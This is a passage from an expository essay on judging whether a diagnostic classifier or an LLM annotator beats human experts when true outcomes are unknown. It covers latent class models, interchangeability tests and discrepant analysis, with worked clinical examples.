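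The published confidences apply to the lower ceilings, which can be checked by putting the numbers into the formula. With the stricter ceiling of 0.904, the confidence for SNLI is only about 0.7. For the two-answer SST task and its ceiling of 0.960, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no certificate. The lower ceilings are reasonable if the annotators are similarly accurate, but the confidence of 0.9999 does not apply to the comparison of 0.919 with 0.904.

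Beating the average annotator is also a modest achievement when the annotators are crowd workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that serious limitations in language benchmarks of this kind affect any comparison between people and models.

### Does the model repeat the panel's mistakes?

The confidence takes the assumption behind the floor for granted. With two possible answers, a model that is not right when the panel is wrong must be repeating the panel's answer. The assumption then requires the model to be right at least half the time when the panel is wrong. If r is the share of the panel's mistakes on which the model is right, then

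accuracy of model − L = P(panel wrong) × (2r − 1).

An r of 0.5 makes the floor exact, and a lower r means that the model's accuracy is below its supposed floor.

Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on two artificial tasks. Ten crowd workers looked at 100 computer-generated images of 20 to 40 shapes and picked the most common colour or the most common shape. When the human answer on colour was wrong, both programs tested were always right. When the human answer on shape was wrong, the stronger program was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But the programs were trained on computer-generated images, presumably labelled by the software that drew them, so they could not have learned people's counting errors.

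A classifier trained on doctors' diagnoses can learn the mistakes that most of them make. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a harmless feature on their scans that four in five doctors mistake for the illness, and every doctor is right about the other 800. The doctors' average accuracy is 84%. A classifier trained on many such diagnoses learns the most common diagnosis for each kind of scan, so it calls all 200 patients ill and is 80% accurate.

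Suppose a researcher applies the test with a panel of five doctors. Two doctors agree on 93.6% of patients, which gives a ceiling of 0.974 on the average doctor's accuracy. The majority label is wrong for about 188 of the 200 patients. The model matches the majority label on those 188 and on the other 800, which gives a floor of 0.988 on the model's accuracy. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the confidence would exceed 0.9999. The researcher would conclude that the model is more accurate than the average doctor, although its accuracy is four percentage points lower.

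The researcher can drop the assumption if she knows the panel's error rate. In the worst case, the model repeats all of the panel's mistakes, and its accuracy is L minus that rate. For the five doctors with independent errors, the majority label is wrong for about 1.4% of patients, so the model's floor falls only from 0.94 to 0.926, still above the ceiling of 0.919. In the example with the harmless feature, the panel's error rate is 18.8% and the corrected floor is 0.80, the model's true accuracy. Without outcomes, though, she cannot tell which of the two situations she is in. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to test the assumptions. Only patients the panel got wrong are informative, so if the panel errs on 5% of patients, a sample of 1,000 outcomes would contain about 50 useful cases.

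### Estimating the error rates themselves

A more ambitious method, the latent class model, estimates every rater's TPR and FPR along with the share of patients who are ill. "Latent" refers to the unobserved outcome. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the version that most machine-learning work uses. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

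The model assumes that the raters' errors are independent among the ill and among the healthy, which statisticians call conditional independence. With three raters, the share of patients whom raters 1 and 3 call ill and rater 2 calls healthy is then

π × TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₂) × TPR₃ + (1 − π) × FPR₁ × (1 − FPR₂) × FPR₃.

There is a similar formula for each of the eight possible patterns of answers. The researcher looks for the values of π and the error rates that make the observed patterns most probable. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm finds them as follows:

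1. Guess each patient's outcome, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and compute π and each rater's TPR and FPR from them.
3. With these rates, use Bayes' rule to compute each patient's chance of being ill, given the answers that patient received.
4. Go back to step 2, now counting a patient with a 10% chance of illness as one tenth of an ill patient and nine tenths of a healthy one. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

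Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", though *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a run of limited length may not reach the best solution. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the same algorithm for combining several language models' answers, and says it outperforms majority voting when the raters have different error patterns.

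*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review by Walter and Irwig (1988), contains data that illustrate the algorithm. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. At least two of the three saw it in 76 men. Treating those 76 men as the true cases gives reader 1 a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.014.

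For the 23 men in whom only reader 1 saw thickening, step 3 multiplies the share of ill men by the chances of the three readers' answers in an ill man, which gives 0.045 × 0.86 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.0015. The same product for healthy men is 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.013. The chance that such a man has the condition is therefore 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.013), or about 10%. The next table gives this chance for every pattern of answers, after one round and at the final estimates.

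| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Chance after one round | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 10% | 27% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 2% | 6% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 10% | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 98% | 99% |
| All three | 34 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The final chances add up to about 92 men with the condition, compared with 76 by majority vote. The readers' estimated TPRs are 0.77, 0.64 and 0.75, all lower than the majority-vote estimates, and their estimated FPRs are 0.011, 0.035 and 0.010. The TPRs are uncertain, with standard errors between 0.11 and 0.17, because few of the men had the condition.

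Reader 2 looks like the weakest of the three. Walter and Irwig also consider that he may have been using different criteria, or that readers 1 and 3 made correlated errors. If their errors were correlated, the model would count reader 2's disagreements with their shared mistakes as errors of his own.

### How many opinions are enough

With R raters, there are 2R + 1 unknowns, two rates for each rater plus the share of ill patients. The raters' yes-or-no answers can form 2ᴿ patterns. The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so only 2ᴿ − 1 of these shares are independent.

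| Raters per patient | Unknowns | Numbers the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Estimating accuracy in a single group of patients requires at least three raters. The researcher must also assume in advance that the raters do better than guessing. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if "ill" and "healthy" are swapped and every rater is usually wrong.

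One of the three raters can be a classifier. A hospital with two doctors' opinions per patient could add the classifier's output and estimate a TPR and FPR for each of the three, if their errors are independent.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two raters are enough to estimate error rates if the data come from two groups of patients with different shares of ill people. Each group's two-by-two table supplies three independent numbers, six in all. If each rater has the same error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns: two TPRs, two FPRs and two shares of ill patients. In a group with few ill patients, most disagreements between the raters are false alarms, while in a group with many, a large part of them are misses.

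Hui and Walter's example uses results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found miss rates of 3.0% for the Mantoux test and 3.3% for the tine test.

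The agreement is good, but the comparison covers only the misses. Hui and Walter say that assuming independent errors is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The two tests here both rely on the body's reaction to tuberculin, so a healthy person who reacts to it may test positive on both.

Applying the same idea to a clinic with one diagnosis per patient could go wrong if the doctor's and the classifier's errors are not independent. The doctor and the classifier would be the two raters, and a second hospital could supply the second group. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* does something similar for two human annotators, using a model's scores to divide the cases into groups. To illustrate the problem, we can add a second hospital to the version of the clinic's file in which the model is better and both raters have a TPR of 0.80.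 Half of the second hospital's patients are ill, and the errors overlap in the same way.

| | True value | Hui and Walter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' TPR | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Doctors' FPR | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Model's TPR | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Model's FPR | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Share ill at the clinic | 10% | 14% |
| Share ill at the second hospital | 50% | 48% |

The method attributes all agreement beyond chance to both raters being right, so it overestimates the accuracy of both. The estimates reproduce the two hospitals' data exactly because six numbers determine six unknowns, which leaves no data to check for a problem.

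### A perfect fit to the wrong question

With four or more raters, the data contain more independent numbers than the model has unknowns, so the researcher can test whether the model fits. But a good fit doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

Suppose again that 10 of the clinic's 100 ill patients show no signs of the illness on their scans, and 45 of its 900 healthy patients seem to show them, so 135 patients look ill. Each doctor diagnoses the illness with probability 0.88 in a patient who looks ill and 0.06 in one who looks healthy, independently of the other doctors. This gives each doctor the usual TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10. Three doctors read every scan, and the fourth reader is one of two programs. One has learned from doctors' diagnoses to recognise the signs perfectly, and the other is always right about the illness.

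| | True TPR | True FPR | Estimated TPR | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doctor | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Program that recognises the signs | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Program that is always right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The latent class model divides the patients into the two groups that best explain the pattern of answers, the 135 who look ill and the 865 who look healthy. Within these groups all errors are independent, so the fit is perfect. Adding patients or doctors would shrink the standard errors around the wrong values. The flawless program gets the lowest TPR in the table because it disagrees with the doctors on exactly the patients whose scans mislead them.

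Walter and Irwig warned that a rater with independent errors can wrongly appear less skilful than the others when the others' errors are positively correlated. They expected such correlation because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. Spencer, in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, studied the gap between the latent class and the true class for diagnoses, jury verdicts and survey answers.

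Statisticians have tried to repair the method by modeling the dependence between tests. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) write that conditional independence is "rarely - if ever - thought to be valid in clinical practice", and compare several models on simulated data. The model that assumes independence did badly under most kinds of dependence. The popular latent trait model, which assumes that each patient has a hidden trait that influences every test, sometimes did even worse. A model that estimates a separate correlation for each pair of tests did best overall.

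A researcher with real data must choose among such models without seeing the outcomes. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* shows that the wrong choice biases the estimates, and that with few tests the usual checks of fit may not distinguish the models. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the estimates from three tests assumed to be independent, and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study motivated by tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, finds severe bias with a few tests and a couple of hundred patients, and recommends collecting some true answers when the fit is poor. Cerullo and colleagues report a coding error in a latent trait model from one such study, but the case for collecting true answers doesn't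 depend on that model.

Medical AI research still assumes that experts' errors are independent because this is convenient. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the EM algorithm to learn how reliable each expert is as new cases arrive, and requests further opinions only until the label is certain enough. On three datasets with known answers, the method needed up to 50% fewer opinions at similar accuracy. When two experts with an accuracy of 0.9 agree on a yes-or-no question, its formula gives a confidence of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. If every expert is wrong about the same 5% of patients, the label is right in at most 95% of such cases, and the method would stop requesting opinions too early.

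Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates agreement rather than accuracy. The study used one program's decisions on 1,144 cell nuclei from five patients, and the readings of five people, to estimate how often the program would agree with a new reader of the same kind. The measured agreement was about 0.55. The estimate ranged from 0.42 to 0.65 depending on Olayinka's assumptions, including those about missing readings and how the program's errors related to the readers'. Estimating accuracy would require further assumptions about how often the readers are right.

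### Bounds when the doctors' error rates are roughly known

Economists often handle such problems by reporting every value that the data and a stated assumption allow, which they call partial identification. One example is the earlier range of 0.20 to 1.00 for the model's TPR, which assumed that the doctors' TPR of 0.8 and FPR of 0.1 are known. Obradović proves that the TPR and the FPR cannot vary separately within such a range. The model called 152 patients ill, so each additional ill patient among them means one false alarm fewer, and

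FPR = (152 − 100 × TPR) / 900.

The possible pairs lie on a straight line, from which the following table shows four points.

| Ill patients among the 152 | Model's TPR | Model's FPR | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.147 | 78.8% |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.086 | 89.8% |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.058 | 94.8% |

A further assumption, which Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", shortens the line. Under this assumption, when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to be right. He has in mind pairs such as the two Covid-19 tests, which depend on swabs from the same place. The assumption is also plausible for a classifier trained on the doctors' diagnoses, because its training data include their mistakes.

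In the clinic, the doctors missed 20 ill patients, so the model can have found at most 10 of them. The doctors also raised 90 false alarms, and the model must have repeated at least 45, so at most 65 of the 110 patients whom both called ill are truly ill. The model's TPR is therefore at most (65 + 10) / 100 = 0.75, below the doctors' 0.80, and this rules out the last two rows of the table. The model's accuracy could still be 0.8 points higher than the doctors' because it raises fewer false alarms.

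Xu and colleagues' floor depends on nearly the opposite assumption, that the model is right at least half the time when the panel is wrong. The same hospital data can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the assumption the researcher chooses.

The doctors' error rates are rarely known exactly, but Obradović's method also accepts a range for each rate and combines the results for every pair of values in the two ranges. Suppose a respectable earlier study put the TPR of the clinic's doctors between 0.7 and 0.9 and their FPR between 0.05 and 0.15. The number of ill patients could then be anything from 27 to 185, and the model's TPR could be anything from 0 to 1, so nothing could be concluded about it.

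The bounds are much narrower when the reference makes only one kind of error. If the clinic's doctors never raised a false alarm and had a TPR of 0.9, the model's TPR would be between 0.58 and 0.68. Obradović's Covid-19 example has such a reference, and his bounds put the rapid test's true sensitivity between 76.1% and 80%. The test's apparent sensitivity was 84.6%, which met the FDA's initial requirement of an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for emergency authorisation. In data from an independent study of the same test, some of the sensitivity ranges were only 0.7 percentage points wide.

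Doctors who read scans make both false positive and false negative errors, and when an illness is rare, a small uncertainty about their false positive rate means a large uncertainty about how many of their positive diagnoses are correct. Thibodeau, whose earlier work Obradović cites, obtained bounds by assuming that the reference is at least as accurate as the new test. A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier is better than the doctors can't assume that.

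Measuring a reference's error rates also seems to require a second reference with known error rates, which would require a third, and so on. Obradović suggests latent class estimates like Hui and Walter's, which again assume independent errors. He also suggests autopsies, biopsies and patients' responses to treatment, all of which reveal the outcome for at least some patients.

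## Can the classifier be shown to be as good as one more doctor?

A hospital that is short of radiologists may only need a program that can do the work of one more doctor, not one that diagnoses better than the doctors it has. Its doctors already disagree with one another, so it can check whether disagreement would rise if the program took one doctor's place. This requires the program's answers and those of at least two doctors who read the same cases independently, but no outcomes.

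### Swapping one reader

Radiologists use this idea to decide whether one imaging method can replace another. The statistician Nancy Obuchowski and her co-authors set out the procedure, known as an interchangeability test. Applied to a diagnostic model, its index is

γ = P(two doctors agree) − P(a doctor and the model agree).

*MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, for example, compared how often two readers agreed when both used a standard MRI protocol and when one used a shorter protocol. The researcher fixes a margin for γ in advance and accepts the replacement only if the upper end of the confidence interval for γ is below that margin.

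When there are only two possible answers, γ can be counted directly. If two doctors disagree about a patient, the model must side with one of them, so it matches a doctor half the time. If they agree, the model either matches both or contradicts both. Therefore

γ = P(the model contradicts two doctors who agree) − ½ × P(the doctors disagree).

Suppose two of the clinic's doctors and the invented model, at its cutoff of 0.2, judge the 1,000 patients and all err independently. The doctors disagree on about 194 patients, and the model contradicts both of them on about 83, so γ = 0.083 − 0.097 = −0.014. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.01, so the model passes with a margin of 0.05. With only 100 patients, the interval would run from −0.09 to 0.06, and the same model would fail for lack of data.

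Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when an illness is rare. A program that labels every patient healthy agrees with a doctor on the 830 patients she clears, while another doctor agrees with her on only 806 patients. The program's γ is −0.024, so it passes the test more easily than the real model does. The researcher has to look at the diagnosed and cleared patients separately, or use a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

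For measurements, γ compares squared differences instead of how often answers match. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* applied this version to test whether doctors can use either of two X-ray views to measure the slope of a child's hip socket. It required the square root of γ to be below 3 degrees. If measurements on the same view typically differed by 4 degrees and those on different views by 5, γ would be 25 − 16 = 9, and its square root, 3, would just fail.

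Several groups have applied the index to AI programs. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* compared three physicians with a program that estimates skeletal age, and *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* compared three readers with a program that measures pelvic X-rays.

Other studies compare the same two kinds of agreement but do not set a margin. *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model* examined a program that measures the width of the heart relative to the chest. The agreement between two thoracic radiologists was 0.972, on a scale where 1 means identical measurements. Between the program and the radiologists it was 0.959, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.192). This does not establish that the program is as good as another radiologist, because a study with few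 patients will often find no significant difference even for a poor program. An interchangeability test instead requires evidence that the loss in agreement is smaller than a set margin. If we take the least favourable end of each published confidence interval, the loss could be as large as 0.982 − 0.945 = 0.037. The program would then pass with a margin of 0.05 but not with one of 0.02.

### The alternative annotator test

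Researchers in other fields face the same decision when they want a large language model to label data in place of human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure for justifying the switch. Applied to doctors, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one doctor. For each case, calculate the share of the remaining doctors who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the left-out doctor.
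2. Let ρ_M be the share of cases on which the model's figure is at least as high as the left-out doctor's, and ρ_D the share on which the doctor's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. The model wins against this doctor if a paired t-test shows that ρ_M is greater than ρ_D − ε, where ε is a margin that reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every doctor, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

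As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.2 for experts. The margin is widest for experts because their labels cost the most, but such a wide margin is awkward for medicine. Suppose a program has the same TPR of 0.80 as the clinic's doctors but an FPR of 0.30, so it raises 270 false alarms instead of 90. Its accuracy is 71%, compared with the doctors' 89%. In a test against three such doctors with independent errors, ρ_M is about 0.79 and ρ_D about 0.94. Since 0.79 is more than 0.94 − 0.2, the test counts the program as beating all three doctors if it uses all 1,000 patients. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to justify a different margin, including by the consequences of mistakes, and to demand more wins when the stakes are high.

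They tried the test on ten datasets with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results could vary a lot within one task. In a set of skin lesion images, annotators had scored features such as asymmetry and the number of colours. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators and GPT-4o against none. All the models that could read images passed on the colour features but did poorly on the shape features. The annotators were undergraduate students, so a pass means that the model could replace a student, not a dermatologist.

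The test needs at least three annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend that the annotators label 50 to 100 cases. With an ε of 0.1, however, the models usually needed 100 to 150.

### A stricter version

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same cases. Hospital records rarely meet this requirement, because whoever is on duty reads the scan. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The procedure draws three human labels for each case, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares the chance-corrected agreement within the original panel to that within the altered one. It repeats this on many resampled sets of cases. The model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

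This margin is much stricter. The program with 270 false alarms would increase the clinic doctors' chance-corrected disagreement by about 19%, and the program that calls everybody healthy by about 29%, so both would fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. About 100 cases were often enough, but questions with two possible answers need more. In simulations with 200 cases and two possible answers, the test accepted 82% of the models that were better than the human annotators. With four or more possible answers, it accepted at least 98%.

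Passing the test is weak evidence if the human annotators barely agree. When chance-corrected human agreement was below 0.05, a model that gave random answers passed in 62% to 92% of simulated runs. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Elangovan and colleagues consider it critical to report accuracy scores separately for each level of expert agreement once overall performance falls below 80%.

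### What does a pass prove?

If errors are independent, agreement is a good guide to accuracy. Let every doctor have accuracy a and the model accuracy b, the same for ill and healthy patients. Then

γ = (2a − 1) × (a − b).

As long as the doctors do better than guessing, γ is negative exactly when the model is more accurate than they are. Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern in one real dataset with known answers, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles that people label correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

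The relationship can reverse when doctors share errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 200 have a harmless feature that four in five doctors mistake for the illness, and every doctor is right about the other 800. Two doctors agree on 93.6% of the 1,000 patients. The next table uses a margin of 0.05 and assumes enough patients that chance variation can be ignored.

| Who replaces one doctor | Accuracy | Agreement with a doctor | γ | Result |
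|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another doctor | 84% | 93.6% | 0 | Pass |
| Program that gives most doctors' answer | 80% | 96.0% | −0.024 | Pass |
| Program that is always right | 100% | 84.0% | 0.096 | Fail |

The program that repeats the common mistake passes the test although it is less accurate than the doctors, and the flawless program fails. A flawless program agrees with a doctor exactly when she is right, so it fails whenever the doctors' rate of agreement with one another exceeds their accuracy by more than the margin.

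With an ε of 0.2, the alternative annotator test is lenient enough to accept both programs. But Calderon and colleagues also recommend ranking models by the average of ρ_M over all the doctors, and on this measure the program with the common mistake gets 0.998 and the flawless one 0.898. This follows from a theorem in their paper that a model gets the best possible score by always giving the annotators' majority answer.

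Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. They simulated a shared bias, and only 2% of the worse models passed, but the bias was mild. Each simulated annotator made mistakes on random cases, and the annotators shared only a tendency to pick the same wrong answer when they were wrong. With two possible answers, there is only one wrong answer, so the shared tendency changes nothing. The simulation therefore doesn't cover patients who mislead most doctors at once.

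Such overlap is common. *Grayscale ultrasound radiomics for characterizing subpleural pulmonary lesions* compared a program with the consensus of six radiologists on 331 cases. The program was wrong on 81, the radiologists on 67, and both on 40. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 16. A hospital without the correct answers would have counted all 40 agreements as successes.

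An interchangeability test can also reject a program that is as accurate as the experts. In *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks*, a program had an AUC of 0.857 on an external test set, and two radiologists had AUCs of 0.799 and 0.749. The confidence intervals overlap, so part of this lead may be luck, but the program was probably not worse than the radiologists. However, its agreement with them was poor, with a kappa of 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.67 between the two radiologists. An interchangeability test based on these figures would probably have rejected the program.

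An equivalence version of the test rejects some better models by design, because it requires that the model neither lower nor raise agreement by more than the margin. When Omar and colleagues changed their test in this way, the share of better models that passed fell from 98.4% to 3.0%. They recommend this version only for studies of the differences between annotators, and a hospital has no reason to use it.

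Calderon and colleagues test whether a model outperforms people by replacing the other annotators' answers with the true ones and setting ε to zero. The clinic lacks the outcomes this test requires. Xu and colleagues use bounds to try to show superiority without outcomes, but the bounds depend on an assumption about how often the model repeats the panel's mistakes.

### When parity is enough

Defenders of these tests can reply that the hospital's alternative to the program is another radiologist. She would probably make the mistakes that radiologists share, so a program that makes them too leaves patients no worse off. Omar and colleagues add that the program is much cheaper, so a buyer may reasonably accept a small loss.

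This is a good argument for replacing one doctor, but not for replacing several. If three of the clinic's doctors make independent errors and decide by majority vote, they misdiagnose about 36 of the 1,000 patients. Replacing one of them with a program that has the same TPR and FPR, and whose errors are independent of theirs, leaves the number at 36. Replacing all three with copies of the program raises it to 110, because the copies always vote the same way. The program passes the interchangeability test in both cases, because the test replaces only one reader.

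A regulator may also accept parity. Companies usually bring AI radiology programs to the American market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, rather than to a doctor. Under the FDA's 2007 guidance, scores against clinicians' labels should be called sensitivity and specificity only if specialists accept those labels as a reference standard.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, make the same distinction for AI models that grade the output of other medical AI systems. They would let a study report sensitivity only if clinicians settled the correct labels independently of the model, by a method fixed in advance. They also separate clinicians' mistakes from differences in judgment. Whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care is a question with a right answer, so if clinicians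 disagree, someone is mistaken. Whether the note is complete enough can be a matter of judgment, in which case a study should claim only that the model falls within the range of clinicians' opinions.

A company that has run only an interchangeability test can say that its program agrees with radiologists about as often as they agree with one another. The test doesn't show how often the program is right, which matters for most diagnoses because the patient either has the illness or doesn't.

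## Which outcome data would settle the comparison?

A hospital can find out whether a model or a doctor is more accurate using outcomes for only the patients on whom they disagree. These patients are usually a small minority, so the hospital may be able to afford a definitive test for each of them.

### Checking only the disagreements

Suppose the clinic installs an improved model that disagrees with the doctors about 110 of the 1,000 patients. The clinic calls those 110 back for a biopsy or another test that shows whether they have the illness. The outcomes for the other 890 patients remain unknown.

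| Group of patients | Number on file | Of these ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both say ill | 108 | ? |
| Only the model says ill | 48 | 12 |
| Only the doctor says ill | 62 | 8 |
| Both say not ill | 782 | ? |

The model is right about 66 of the 110: the 12 ill patients whom only the model caught and the 54 healthy patients whom only the doctors called ill. The doctors are right about the other 44. By the formula for disagreements, the model's accuracy is 0.11 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 2.2 percentage points higher than the doctors'.

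This lead could be luck. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the model's wins and the doctors' wins would have a standard deviation of √110, or 10.5. The actual difference is 22, so

z = (66 − 44) / √110 = 2.1.

By McNemar's test, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

The same counts reveal the direction of the differences in TPR and FPR, because patients about whom both sides are right or both are wrong cancel out:

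TPR of model − TPR of doctors = (12 − 8) / number of ill patients

FPR of model − FPR of doctors = (36 − 54) / number of healthy patients.

The clinic doesn't know how many of its patients are ill, but whatever the number is, the model finds more of them than the experts do and raises fewer false alarms. If 100 are ill, its TPR is 4 points higher and its FPR 2 points lower. The evidence for each difference is weaker than the evidence for the model's overall lead. The TPR difference is based on only 20 ill patients (z = 0.9) and the FPR difference on 90 healthy ones (z = 1.9).

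If the model were better on one rate and worse on the other, the clinic could still choose between the model and the doctors, because the total harm depends on how many errors of each kind they make. Suppose the model missed 4 more ill patients than the doctors but raised 18 fewer false alarms. The model would then be the better choice if a missed illness is less than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

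The check has to show what the outcome actually was. The FDA warns that a check that is not a reference standard provides "little or no useable information" about the new test. For example, a third doctor who misses the same things as the first would agree with her even when the model was right.

### Why the same checks give the wrong error rates

The model and the doctors can both be wrong about the same patient, so their agreement is not enough to fill in the two question marks. Laboratories use the term discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, for the practice of assuming that two tests are right whenever they agree. Here, the clinic would count all 108 patients in the first row as ill and all 782 in the last row as healthy. Suppose that 72 of the 108 and 8 of the 782 are actually ill.

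| | Model's TPR | Model's FPR | Doctors' TPR | Doctors' FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements assumed correct | 94% | 4.1% | 91% | 6.2% |
| Truth | 84% | 8.0% | 80% | 10.0% |

All four rates look better than they are because the assumption removes every error that the model and the doctors share.

The method was common in evaluating tests for infectious diseases. The established test, growing the microbe in a culture, misses some infected people, so a more sensitive DNA test will be positive for some patients whose culture was negative. Counting all of these results as false alarms would be unfair to the new test. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes how laboratories therefore retested those samples and reclassified the patient as infected if the DNA result was confirmed. This recheck can only help the new test, since nobody looks for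 infections that it missed.

Some defenders argued that the resulting specificity had hardly any bias. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this and called the method "biased and unscientific". *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* calculated that the method usually overestimates a test's performance, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of all the tests involved and on the share of abnormal samples. The FDA gives an example with 220 patients in which a test's true sensitivity is 86% (44 of 51) but appears to be 98% (45 of 46) after discrepant resolution. It also points out that apparent agreement would improve even if the disagreements were settled by coin flip. In the clinic, doing so would raise apparent agreement from 89% to about 94.5%.

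The FDA accepts that checking disagreements against a reference standard shows which method is right more often, but says it cannot show how much more often. The clinic does know that the gap is 2.2 points among these 1,000 patients. It also knows that the doctors are wrong about at least 66 patients, but not how many mistakes they share with the model, so their error rate could be 7% or 15%. The clinic also cannot apply the result to a hospital with a different share of ill patients.

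To estimate the error rates themselves, the clinic also has to test a random sample of the patients on whom the two sides agree. Suppose it tests 50 of the 108 and finds 33 ill, and tests 200 of the 782 and finds 2 ill. Scaled up, that is about 71 ill patients in the first group and 8 in the second. Adding the 20 from the disagreements gives 99, of whom the model caught about 83. Its estimated TPR is 84%, and the clinic has tested 360 patients instead of 1,000.

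The estimate depends heavily on the two ill patients found among the 200, because each represents about four. If the sample had contained no ill patients, the estimated TPR would be 91%, and with five it would be 75%. When an illness is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the large group whom everybody considers healthy.

The clinic doesn't need to test the patients whom neither side called ill if it only needs to know how the two sides compare. Testing all 218 patients whom at least one side called ill would show that the model found 84 ill patients and the doctors 80. The ratio of their TPRs is 84/80 = 1.05, however many ill patients both of them missed. The tests would also show that the model called 72 healthy patients ill and the doctors 90, so the ratio of their FPRs is 72/90 = 0.8.

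### Waiting for later diagnoses

A clinic that has only old records cannot call the patients back, but many illnesses reveal themselves in time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. Women in the British programme have a mammogram every three years, so this period includes the next round. The study reports how many cancers each side detected, which is enough to calculate what the rates mean for 10,000 women:

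| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist to read the mammogram | 0.437 | 0.952 | 75 | 472 |
| Program | 0.541 | 0.943 | 93 | 560 |

The program finds 18 more cancers and raises 88 more false alarms, or about five for each additional cancer. Most people would probably accept that trade, but this is a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer.

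Follow-up makes both the radiologists and the program look worse at finding cancer than they are, because some of the cancers were invisible or did not yet exist when the woman had her mammogram. It also puts the program at a disadvantage. A woman soon had further tests if the radiologists suspected cancer, but nobody acted on a warning from the program alone, so a correct warning counted as a false alarm unless the cancer surfaced within the 39 months.

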